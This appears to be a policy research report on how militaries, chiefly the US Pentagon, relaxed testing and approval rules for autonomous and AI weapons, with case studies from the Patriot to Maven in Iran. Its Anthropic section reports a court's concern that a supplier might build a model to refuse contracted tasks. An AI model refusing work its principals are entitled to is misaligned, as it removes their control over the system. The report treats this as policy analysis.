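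These rules were permissive from the start. When the Pentagon released the 2023 edition, Horowitz, who then ran the office responsible for it, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. That edition was still the latest in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). So the Trump administration inherited a process that already allowed officials to approve autonomous weapons and to grant waivers in an emergency.

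### Fewer people to check the tests

The Pentagon's operational test office evaluates whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. It is independent of the services that buy the weapons, and it approves the operational test plans for the largest programmes. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46. He said that some of its work was redundant and that the change would help weapons reach troops faster.

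The administration then asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The staff cut left the testing rules unchanged, and the services still run their own tests. But fewer outsiders now check the results, and a service that wants a weapon has a reason to interpret its own results favorably. The cut probably weakened a safeguard more directly than any other American change, although Hegseth justified it more as a way to reduce bureaucracy than as a response to foreign competition.

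### The January strategy and the April doctrine

In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). In his AI strategy, he described military AI as a race that the fastest side wins, and told officials to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as its users intend.

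That may be good advice for some systems. A clumsy program for ordering spare parts does little harm, and troops can help improve it. The advice is much worse for a weapon that selects human targets. The directive requires more evidence when a mistake could do more harm, whereas the strategy ranks the two risks the same way for every system.

The strategy did not repeal Directive 3000.09. But Hegseth also set up a team to remove obstacles to AI and gave it authority to waive requirements not set by law. Because the directive is Pentagon policy and not a statute, the team could in principle waive some of its requirements. It is not publicly known whether the team has ever waived a requirement for a weapon.

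In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon did not publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. According to a chapter on the future of targeting, American forces may need "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of war and adversaries' "own advances in AI". It describes an expected move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

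This doctrine is the clearest case of an official American document citing rivals as a reason for more autonomy. It echoes Robert Work's question about machines that decide faster. But the doctrine uses the word "may", and it approves no weapon. It also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and says the military needs clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from several years of work on exercises, wargames and forecasts, so rivalry may not have been the only reason for them.

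The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This describes current practice, so it does not contradict a prediction about the future. A defence official went further in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, claiming that under Directive 3000.09 people had always stayed in the loop when forces used autonomous functions. The directive does not require this, and its reviews are mainly for deciding which weapons may select their own targets.

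Decision-support software does not fire anything, so it may fall outside the directive's review even if commanders accept nearly all of its recommendations. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that finds and selects targets as a weapon system. This would extend the review to the kind of AI that American forces have used most heavily in Iran.

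### The overdue revision of the directive

Pentagon officials had wanted to change the directive before the president ordered them to. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was connecting AI targeting to autonomous munitions faster than the directive's designers had expected. Emil Michael, the head of research, replied that the policy "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief. He cited what adversaries could do and "the lessons we learned in Iran".

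Michael argued that different autonomous weapons carry different levels of risk and that the policy should reflect this. His examples were machines that hunt for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and space-based interceptors that might have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. Both target objects rather than people, and a person might not have time to approve the interceptor's shot. This is a reasonable argument for changing the rules, but it supports faster approval for missile defences much better than for weapons that attack people.

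President Trump ordered the revision on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year after that. The memorandum justifies the hurry by blaming earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and claiming that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

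The memorandum still calls for "rigorous" measures to make AI reliable and controllable, and it orders the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to prepare standard testing methods within 120 days. It also calls for a national test range for military AI, if Congress provides the money. A shared range and shared methods could make testing faster without weakening it.

But the memorandum also cancelled a national security memorandum from the Biden administration and its associated guidance, which had set minimum practices for high-impact uses of AI. Officials had 90 days to write a replacement, so whether this loosened the rules depends on what they wrote.

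The new directive was due on 3 September. The Washington Post reported that three weeks later the Pentagon had still not published one. Without a published text, nobody outside the government can tell whether the revision will keep both senior reviews.

People who know the directive disagree about how much to worry. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that he feared the Pentagon would change the policy without thinking through the consequences. Horowitz was less concerned because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Tan argued in July that the definitions need an update more than an overhaul. Senator Mike Rounds said that any policy might be outdated within six months and that the people writing it had to consider what adversaries were doing. This is a good reason to revise the policy often, but not a basis for deciding how much evidence officials should require.

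### The rules a Senate panel approved

While the administration was preparing to revise the directive, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put much of it into law. Its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill, finished on 10 June, would write the existing review process into statute and specify how the Pentagon must test autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would also require that people be able to supervise and stop the weapons, and that the weapons record how they selected targets.

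The draft would also set up a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If each service keeps its own records, a fault that appears once in 1,000 uses may look like bad luck to each of them. A shared database would make the pattern easier to see.

If these rules became law, Hegseth could no longer remove the review by rewriting his own directive. But the committee was not trying to stop autonomous weapons. According to NOTUS, it told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the draft does not specify in detail what human judgment would involve.

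The committee's plan would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against realistic opponents, but the administration wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. Another part of the bill would create a robotics command with authority to run operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A command that exists to field autonomous weapons would then help judge whether they were ready. The services already test weapons they want to buy, so this would not be unusual, but it would make an independent check more important. The bill had not become law by early December.

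### Delay as an operational risk

The Pentagon's most concrete change to its approval procedures covers weapons that defend against drones. In a memorandum signed on 28 September, Hegseth told officials to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Any official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force in charge of counter-drone work, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

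The Pentagon's announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reproduced, describes several ways to save time. Officials must reuse relevant test results from other parts of the government. They can give temporary approval when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers generally have 10 days to review a weapon once they have the necessary information.

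Most of these measures speed up safeguards without removing them. Repeating the same safety review in three services adds little knowledge, and a temporary approval based on good tests can be a sensible way to learn more. The memorandum is fairly consistent with the purpose of testing if officials count updates to target-recognition software as a "material change". Otherwise, they may rely on test results from what is effectively a different weapon.

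The paperwork also encourages officials to approve systems. An official who refuses has to justify the decision in writing, and under a corrected version of 5 November the Pentagon records the refusal as a "risk of inaction". If a reviewer thinks a system is probably safe but wants another month of tests, waiting creates a record that may reach Hegseth's office. A temporary approval avoids this, so even an honest reviewer would probably approve more systems under these rules.

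Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that the corrected guidance also dropped a statement that a particular Pentagon lawyer would help coordinate a "fielding review". The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change, which may only mean that a different lawyer now handles the work.

The memorandum was a response to drone threats more than to an arms race. Unknown drones had been flying over American bases, which gave the military a good reason to hurry regardless of what its rivals were building. A spokesperson said that the task force would not accept slow bureaucracy "when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Many counter-drone systems do not use machine learning, and those that use it mainly attack machines rather than people.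 The case for accepting less evidence is strongest for weapons like these, though a mistake near an airport could still be disastrous.

### Did any of this put weapons into service?

The table applies the same questions to each American step. "Rivals" includes adversaries and competitors that a document does not name individually.

| Step | Does it give rivals as a reason? | What happens to safeguards? | Does it put a weapon into service? |
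|---|---|---|---|
| Test-office staff cuts, May 2025 | Not as the main reason | Weakens independent checking, leaves the rules unchanged | No |
| AI strategy, January 2026 | Yes, it describes a race | Accepts more risk and lets officials waive some requirements | No |
| Targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Yes | Removes none, but anticipates more autonomy | No |
| Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | Yes, together with bureaucracy | Keeps testing, cancels older guidance and reopens the directive | No |
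| Senate panel's rules, June 2026 | Not in the rules themselves | Would add legal safeguards | No, and not yet law |
| Counter-drone memorandum, September 2026 | It cites the threat from drones | Mostly speeds up reviews, but makes refusal harder | Not by itself; later approvals may |

None of these steps approves a specific AI weapon, so any effect would appear only in later decisions. The clearest example of an American weapon fielded quickly is SpektreWorks's copy of the Shahed, but the firm won its contract in 2025, before the 2026 documents. Steckler found that overall adoption remains slow. The Army aims to field autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and other systems by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review. Those weapons will be a better test of whether the new attitude leads to premature fielding.

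The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Six of the 10 officials said their teams had found risks in using the systems in the field. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

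The last answer, about monitoring, is the most worrying because a military needs monitoring to learn when an enemy's new tactic has made its test results obsolete. Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring plan before fielding for weapons that need senior review. But KJZZ reports that some of the projects were at an early stage and that most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. Ten projects are also too few to show how common the problems are.

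The Pentagon is also short of staff for this work. Its responsible AI division had authority to hire 10 people in 2023, but had filled only three of those posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. The shortage began before the current administration, so it isn't entirely a result of haste.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Until 2026, companies that supplied military AI set some of the limits on its use. Anthropic provided its Claude models to the Pentagon's classified networks under terms that restricted certain uses. According to NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that people should make the final decision to use force. He also objected to mass surveillance.

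The Pentagon wanted suppliers to allow every lawful use. Michael told the Senate in May that Anthropic's terms prevented work on battle management, directing interceptors and developing weapons. He also complained that the company had questioned whether the military had used Claude appropriately in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to The Cipher Brief, he said this showed Anthropic was not a reliable partner, and added that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

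Anthropic doubted that the model was reliable enough to use as part of a weapon, while the Pentagon doubted that the company would let it use the model when it needed to. Both concerns could be justified, since a weapon is dangerous if its software misidentifies targets and useless if the supplier can stop it from working.

In March the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to stop military contractors from using Claude. The company challenged each designation in a separate court, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements.

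The other challenge failed on 25 September, when an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but said the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed.

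The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The court still found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. The Pentagon's concern about updates is reasonable, because an update can invalidate earlier tests whatever the supplier intends. The Pentagon could address this by testing each update before accepting it, but that would not help with restrictions the company built into the model from the start.

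The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She distinguished a supplier that secretly sabotages a product from one that openly says what the product will not do. The quotation comes from Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, which appears to be a copy of an ABC News report.

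The case was still open in late November. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

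The dispute was over contracts and statutes, so neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon. Deciding that would require test results for a particular weapon and task. The dispute showed that the Pentagon was willing to give up a capable model rather than accept a supplier's limits. This may have slowed adoption at first, because military users had to replace software they already relied on. In the longer run, it may remove a safeguard if other suppliers conclude that they will lose contracts by setting such limits.

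The administration has also been somewhat inconsistent. The White House chief of staff overruled the Pentagon on Anthropic's contract with the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department. According to The Cipher Brief, the revised contract dropped the demand that Anthropic allow any lawful use of Claude and restricted how the agency could use it on Americans' data.

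### Approval in Ukraine, Britain, China and Russia

Ukraine has loosened approval more than the United States has, and it had a far more urgent reason. During the war, its defence ministry simplified the procedure for approving new weapons. Officials say approval now takes weeks, when it once could take years. The manufacturer demonstrates that the weapon works as claimed, and the ministry gives it a code that lets the state buy it in bulk. Units can also get drones from donors or buy them directly. In 2025, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology agency, Brave1, invited foreign companies to send their weapons for trials at the front.

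Much of the testing therefore takes place after fielding, which can produce evidence very quickly. At 9,000 drones a day, Ukrainian forces use 300 in less than an hour, although they would not all be the same model. Crews can reject a drone that works badly. Ukraine also gives units points for strikes they confirm on video, and units can spend those points on more equipment. Drones that hit their targets tend to attract more orders.

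This system is much better at finding drones that miss than drones that hit the wrong people. Crews have much more reason to record a destroyed tank than to report a strike on a civilian car. An autonomous drone without a video link may leave no record, so using it in combat would provide little of the evidence that the military didn't collect before fielding it.

Britain has kept more formal controls. Its 2022 policy on military AI rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". A 2024 defence ministry directive requires teams to assess the risks of AI projects and send the riskiest ones to more senior officials. The government's 2025 defence review tried to save time in contracting instead, aiming to sign contracts for some commercial technology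 within three months. Signing contracts faster need not weaken testing, provided the contracts do not fix the testers' deadline in advance.

China and Russia have not published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09. China's military introduced general rules on equipment testing in 2022 that emphasise realistic combat conditions, but they do not show how much evidence an autonomous weapon needs or who can waive a test. Russia's Molniya drone went from volunteers' workshops to the front, which suggests that Russia's approval process is at least as loose as Ukraine's, though the drone's simple guidance is less risky than software that selects its own targets.

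The White House's claim that competitors care little about human oversight is hard to check. Russia's use of drones that apparently choose their own targets gives it some support. There is too little public evidence to say whether Chinese testers are more or less careful than American ones, so American officials who loosen their own rules because they expect China to be careless are largely guessing.

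## What happened when automated weapons were fielded quickly?

When American officials began to loosen their rules in 2025, they had more than twenty years of experience with automated weapons. Each case below describes what a military fielded, what testing it did first, what went wrong or right, and why it hurried. Some of the older systems did not use machine learning, so they are not strictly AI weapons, but they are still useful cases because their crews also had to decide how far to trust a computer.

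### The Patriot in Iraq

The US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March it destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members, and on 2 April it destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The Patriot tracks objects by radar and classifies them with rules that its programmers wrote. In its automatic mode it fires unless the crew stops it.

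A task force of the Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board (2005) found that the Patriot had classified one plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. The equipment meant to identify friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", which was "not exactly a surprise" because it had done badly in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A British inquiry into the Tornado's loss added that the Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and that the plane's own identification equipment had probably failed.

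The Patriot's operating rules and crew training also suited a heavier missile attack than the one it faced. The rules were largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. The two friendly planes brought the total to eleven engagements, so nearly one in five was a mistake.

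The chance of a mistake on any single flight was about 1 in 20,500. By the rule of three from the section on testing, testers would have needed about 61,500 flights without a mistake to rule out a rate that high, which is more than any army could run. But the army could have fixed the identification equipment or set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, as the task force later recommended.

The Patriot did its main job well. The task force counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and the missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. Keeping the Patriot at home until it was safe around friendly aircraft would have left troops exposed to those missiles.

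The Army tried to correct the problem during the war but failed. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), crews put their launchers on standby after the first shooting so that the launchers could not fire by accident. On 2 April a false missile track appeared, and a headquarters told a battery to make its launchers ready. Nobody ordered the battery to fire, but its system was still in automatic mode and fired on its own.

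The neglect had built up over a decade. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Pentagon had spent $3 billion since the 1991 Gulf War improving the Patriot's defense against ballistic missiles. Iraq had fired such missiles in 1991, and commanders feared that it would use chemical warheads in 2003. Iraq's missiles therefore shaped the Army's priorities, but they were ordinary missiles, not automated systems that the Army felt it had to match.

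The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootings, later argued in *Patriot Wars*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, that this would not be enough. He said a person who watches a screen for weeks and then has to overrule the computer within seconds needs far more training than the Army usually gave.

### Armed robots in Iraq and Syria

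The Army was much more careful with SWORDS, a small tracked robot that carried a machine gun, than it had been with the Patriot. A soldier aimed and fired the gun by remote control, so SWORDS was less automated. The Army sent three of the robots to Iraq in 2007, four years after the Patriot shootings.

In 2008 an Army official said the gun on a SWORDS robot had moved without a command, and news reports claimed the Army had withdrawn the robots. Popular Mechanics later published a correction from the manufacturer, Foster-Miller. The robots were still in Iraq, and the three cases of unintended movement had all happened before the Army certified SWORDS as safe in 2006. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint caused another. In the third, a motor overheated on a steep slope and shut down, and the robot slid backwards. Engineers had added spare wiring and stronger joints.

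Testing had therefore found the faults before the robots were sent to war, but commanders still did not trust the robots. They kept them in fixed positions behind sandbags, where a Foster-Miller executive complained they were no more useful than guns on tripods. By the time of the 2008 reports, none had fired a shot in combat.

The war in Iraq gave the Army a good reason to hurry with armed robots, since a robot could take a soldier's place in a dangerous street. The Army held back anyway, probably because one accident could have discredited armed robots for years. Nobody knows whether holding back led to more or fewer deaths.

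Russia took a much larger robot to Syria with less success. The Uran-9 is a remote-controlled armoured vehicle with a 30-millimetre cannon and anti-tank missiles. In 2018 a deputy defence minister said that Russia had tested it in Syria, and it appeared in that year's Victory Day parade in Moscow.

A few weeks later Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a defence ministry institute, described the results at a conference in St Petersburg. Operators were supposed to control the robot from up to about 3 kilometres away, but among buildings they could control it from only 300 to 500 metres. They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. It could not fire accurately while moving. Anisimov thought such robots would not be able to carry out ordinary combat tasks for another 10 to 15 years.

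These are basic faults. A test range with a few concrete buildings would have revealed the weak radio link, which suggests that the Uran-9 had little realistic testing before it reached Syria. But Russia called the deployment a test, and it is unclear whether the robot ever fought. If it only drove around a guarded area, Russia was still testing the weapon and had not fielded it.

Russia formally took the Uran-9 into service in January 2019, only months after Anisimov's talk. The manufacturer had reportedly improved it by then. The robot has played little visible part in the war in Ukraine.

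Russian officials said that they had tried out more than 200 new types of weapon in Syria, so the Uran-9 was part of a general policy of testing equipment there and probably not a response to a foreign robot. The state arms exporter had also begun to promote it to foreign customers. A combat record helps to sell weapons, although the Uran-9's record in Syria is unlikely to have helped much.

### American trials at sea

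In July 2025 the US Navy tested autonomous boats off the coast of California. A Reuters investigation carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that one boat stalled and, while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit it, rode up over its deck and fell back into the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats. In a test some weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had capsized a support boat and thrown its captain into the sea.

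The OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) lists these accidents as AI failures, in a summary that it labels as AI-generated. But AI may not have been the cause. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) mentions software problems, communication failures and human error, and a faulty command link can stall a boat without any machine learning being involved.

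In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported further setbacks, all involving Anduril. More than a dozen unmanned boats running its software stopped responding during a naval exercise in May, and sailors warned that such failures could cost lives. An Anduril counter-drone system started a fire during a test in Oregon. The company replied that such failures are a normal part of development.

That reply is fair when applied to the tests. A trial is meant to make a weapon fail where the failure does little harm, and a programme that reported no failures would be more worrying. None of these accidents shows that the Navy fielded a boat before it was ready.

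The reply is less convincing when the military buys in bulk before the trials are over. BlackSea was already producing dozens of boats a month for the Navy. If the tests reveal a serious fault, the Navy has to repair a whole fleet, and the officials who spent the money have a reason to play down the fault.

Rivalry with China contributed to the Navy's hurry. The Independent's *The US Navy is spending millions on testing new drone technology* (2025) describes the programme as part of a race with China, and American planners want large numbers of drone boats mainly to help defend Taiwan. But they would have reason to want these boats against a Chinese invasion fleet even if China had no AI. The Navy had also watched Ukraine sink Russian warships with cheap boats, and the companies were competing for large contracts.

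### Project Maven's first week

Fast fielding has also gone fairly well. In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Within eight months its software was helping analysts in the war against the Islamic State.

The software did not work well at first. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan told Defense One at the time that a new location could differ from the training footage in small ways, such as having more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals. His team therefore used the first five days of a deployment to refine the software. Analysts corrected its mistakes, and engineers retrained it and sent out new versions within days.

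This worked because the task was modest. The software drew boxes around objects in video footage, and analysts watching the footage could see when a box was wrong. If the software missed a truck, they lost some time. The same method would be reckless for a weapon that fired at whatever the software marked.

Correcting the software quickly also did not make it reliable everywhere. In 2024, seven years after Maven was first deployed, its main advantage was speed. Figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, reported by Bloomberg that year, showed that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent.

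The order that set up Project Maven gave two reasons for moving quickly. The immediate one was the campaign against the Islamic State, which produced far more footage than analysts could watch. The other was that the Pentagon needed AI to keep its advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". This is evidence that rivalry played some part, although the quoted sentence does not mention rivals' AI.

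### Lavender in Gaza

Israel reportedly gave software the much more dangerous task of identifying suspected militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender used machine learning to rate how likely each person in Gaza was to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

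The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time. The army then allowed officers to use the list widely. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to check that the target was a man.

If the error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. With 300 people in the sample, a measured error rate of 10 percent would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 7 to 13 percent, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people. The real range could be wider, because the officers said commanders sometimes lowered the score needed to mark someone as a target. Checking all 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, less than a week's work for six people.

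These numbers do not measure how many people died because of Lavender's mistakes, since the army did not attack everyone on the list. Many deaths also resulted from human decisions about how many civilians could be killed in a strike. The officers said that the army was willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians to strike one junior militant. Even if Lavender had identified every militant correctly, strikes under those rules would still have killed many bystanders.

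The Israeli army denied the main claim. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, that the software was only a database that helped analysts compare sources, and that analysts checked every target independently. The two accounts differ partly over what to call the software, since the army may see a database that ranks people as a simple tool while an officer in a hurry may see it as a target list. But they contradict each other on how carefully people checked the results.

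Later reporting supports the officers on several points. A New York Times investigation in December 2024 found that Israel had used up much of its list of vetted targets within days and turned to an unproven system that relied heavily on AI. It also found that an order on the first day of the war let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. No outside investigator has published a test of Lavender, so the 10 percent figure depends on the officers' account.

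If that account is right, Lavender is an unusual case of premature fielding, because the army had measured the error rate and accepted it. An error rate of 10 percent might be tolerable in a tool that suggests whom an analyst should study for a day, but it is far too high for a list of people to bomb after a 20-second check.

The haste came from the war, which began when Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. The officers said that their superiors kept demanding more targets. None of the officers mentioned a rival's AI, and Hamas had no comparable system.

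### The Iran war and the school in Minab

The United States used decision-support software on a similar scale when it attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, the Maven Smart System, the successor to the 2017 software, identified the most important targets and helped to choose weapons for them. Palantir's software combines more than 150 sources of data. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times (2026), reports that the software cut work on target lists from hours to several minutes. American commanders said that people made the final decision on every strike.

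On that first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that people give it and does not select targets itself, so the mistake was in the earlier choice of target.

The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. One American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The New York Times (2026) reported in March on a preliminary military finding that officers at US Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

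So the error existed years before the war and did not originate in Maven. The Los Angeles Times reports that the site entered Maven with its old classification, along with other possible targets, and came out among those recommended for the first day.

AI may have contributed. Officials involved in the Pentagon's full investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

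Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military officials who instead blamed outdated data that people had compiled. It notes that reviewers with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Some early reports blamed Anthropic's Claude, which was part of Maven at the time, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot had apparently played no decisive role.

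The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because some people can fail to update a database and others can then trust software to catch the error. Neither account claims that Maven malfunctioned or that it decided by itself to attack a school.

No official body has published a finding that AI contributed. The claim that an investigation found "over-reliance" on AI comes from unnamed officials who described a report that the Pentagon has not released. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and other outlets' stories summarise the same Bloomberg article, so they do not independently confirm the claim. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says Pentagon officials planned to hold the report back until after the November elections at the earliest. They had apparently still not released it by early December.

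United Nations investigators reported in September that they had found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The duty to verify targets applies whether or not a military uses AI.

Several failures unrelated to software may have mattered more. Hegseth had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site, though it is uncertain whether a review would have raised questions about the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a CNN report in which three sources said that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. In 1999, long before Maven, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of a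 similar error in targeting data.

Faster targeting can still increase the number of such errors. Suppose that 1 in 200 entries in a database is badly out of date and that careful checking catches half of them. A staff that carefully checks 100 targets a day would approve one wrong target every four days. If it skipped the check and approved 1,000 a day, it would approve five wrong targets a day. This could happen even if the software made no mistakes. Whether it happened at Minab depends on how much Maven's speed reduced checking, which the Pentagon has not disclosed.

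After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the underlying intelligence for reasons to reject a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that Maven went into a major war without a check that some of its users wrongly assumed it had, and that AI could make targeting mistakes rarer. Targeting experts proposed in NDTV that software could compare targets with public sites such as Google Maps and flag any discrepancy for a person to review.

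The haste on the day came from the Trump administration's plan to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which left less time to confirm each target. Iranian AI was not a reason for the haste. Rivalry may have mattered earlier, since the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 described a race, and the Pentagon had spent the previous year putting Maven at the centre of its operations.

### What caused the haste

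The table gives the main cause in each case. Maven appears twice because the Pentagon used it for very different purposes in 2017 and 2026.

| Case | Evidence of premature fielding | Main cause of haste | Was a rival's AI programme a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, Iraq, 2003 | Strong, because exercises had already revealed the identification fault | The invasion and fear of Iraqi missiles | No |
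| SWORDS, Iraq, 2007 | None, because commanders held the robots back | The war in Iraq | No |
| Maven, 2017 | Weak, because the task was limited and analysts could see mistakes | The war against the Islamic State and too much footage | Possibly a small one; the order mentioned competitors but not their AI |
| Uran-9, Syria, 2018 | Fairly strong, if the trial counts as fielding | A policy of testing weapons in Syria, and probably exports | Not shown |
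| Lavender, Gaza, 2023 | Strong, if the officers' account is right | The war and demand for more targets | No |
| US drone boats, 2025 | None so far, because the failures happened in trials | Fear of a war over Taiwan, and contracts | Possibly; China's navy was a clearer reason |
| Maven, Iran, 2026 | Unsettled until the Pentagon publishes its report | The plan for an overwhelming first attack | Not for the strike; perhaps for the wider adoption of Maven |

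Of the seven systems, only the Patriot was clearly fielded too early. Lavender and the Uran-9 probably were too, which makes at most three, or four if the Pentagon's report shows that Maven was not ready for the way its staff used it. No one has shown that a rival's AI programme was the main reason for haste in any of the seven cases. A war that was already under way or about to begin is a much more common cause.

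This result is weaker than it may appear. SWORDS and the Patriot were fielded before governments worried much about rivals' AI, so they could hardly have confirmed the theory. Investigators also tend to ask why a weapon hit the wrong target, not why a government bought it in a hurry, so a fear of China that influenced a budget five years earlier would rarely appear in an accident report.

Failures are also easier to find than successes or delays. The two Patriot shootings produced several official inquiries. An interceptor that works for ten years attracts little attention, and a weapon that spends an extra year in testing usually produces no news. SWORDS is known as a case of restraint largely because of a false report that the Army had withdrawn it. The record therefore probably makes fast fielding look more dangerous than it is, and caution look rarer than it is.

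Secrecy hides weapons that officials quietly cancelled, but it also hides friendly-fire deaths and strikes on the wrong targets. The Minab strike became public because it killed more than a hundred children in a building visible in satellite images. The same error would probably have remained unknown if it had destroyed an empty warehouse.

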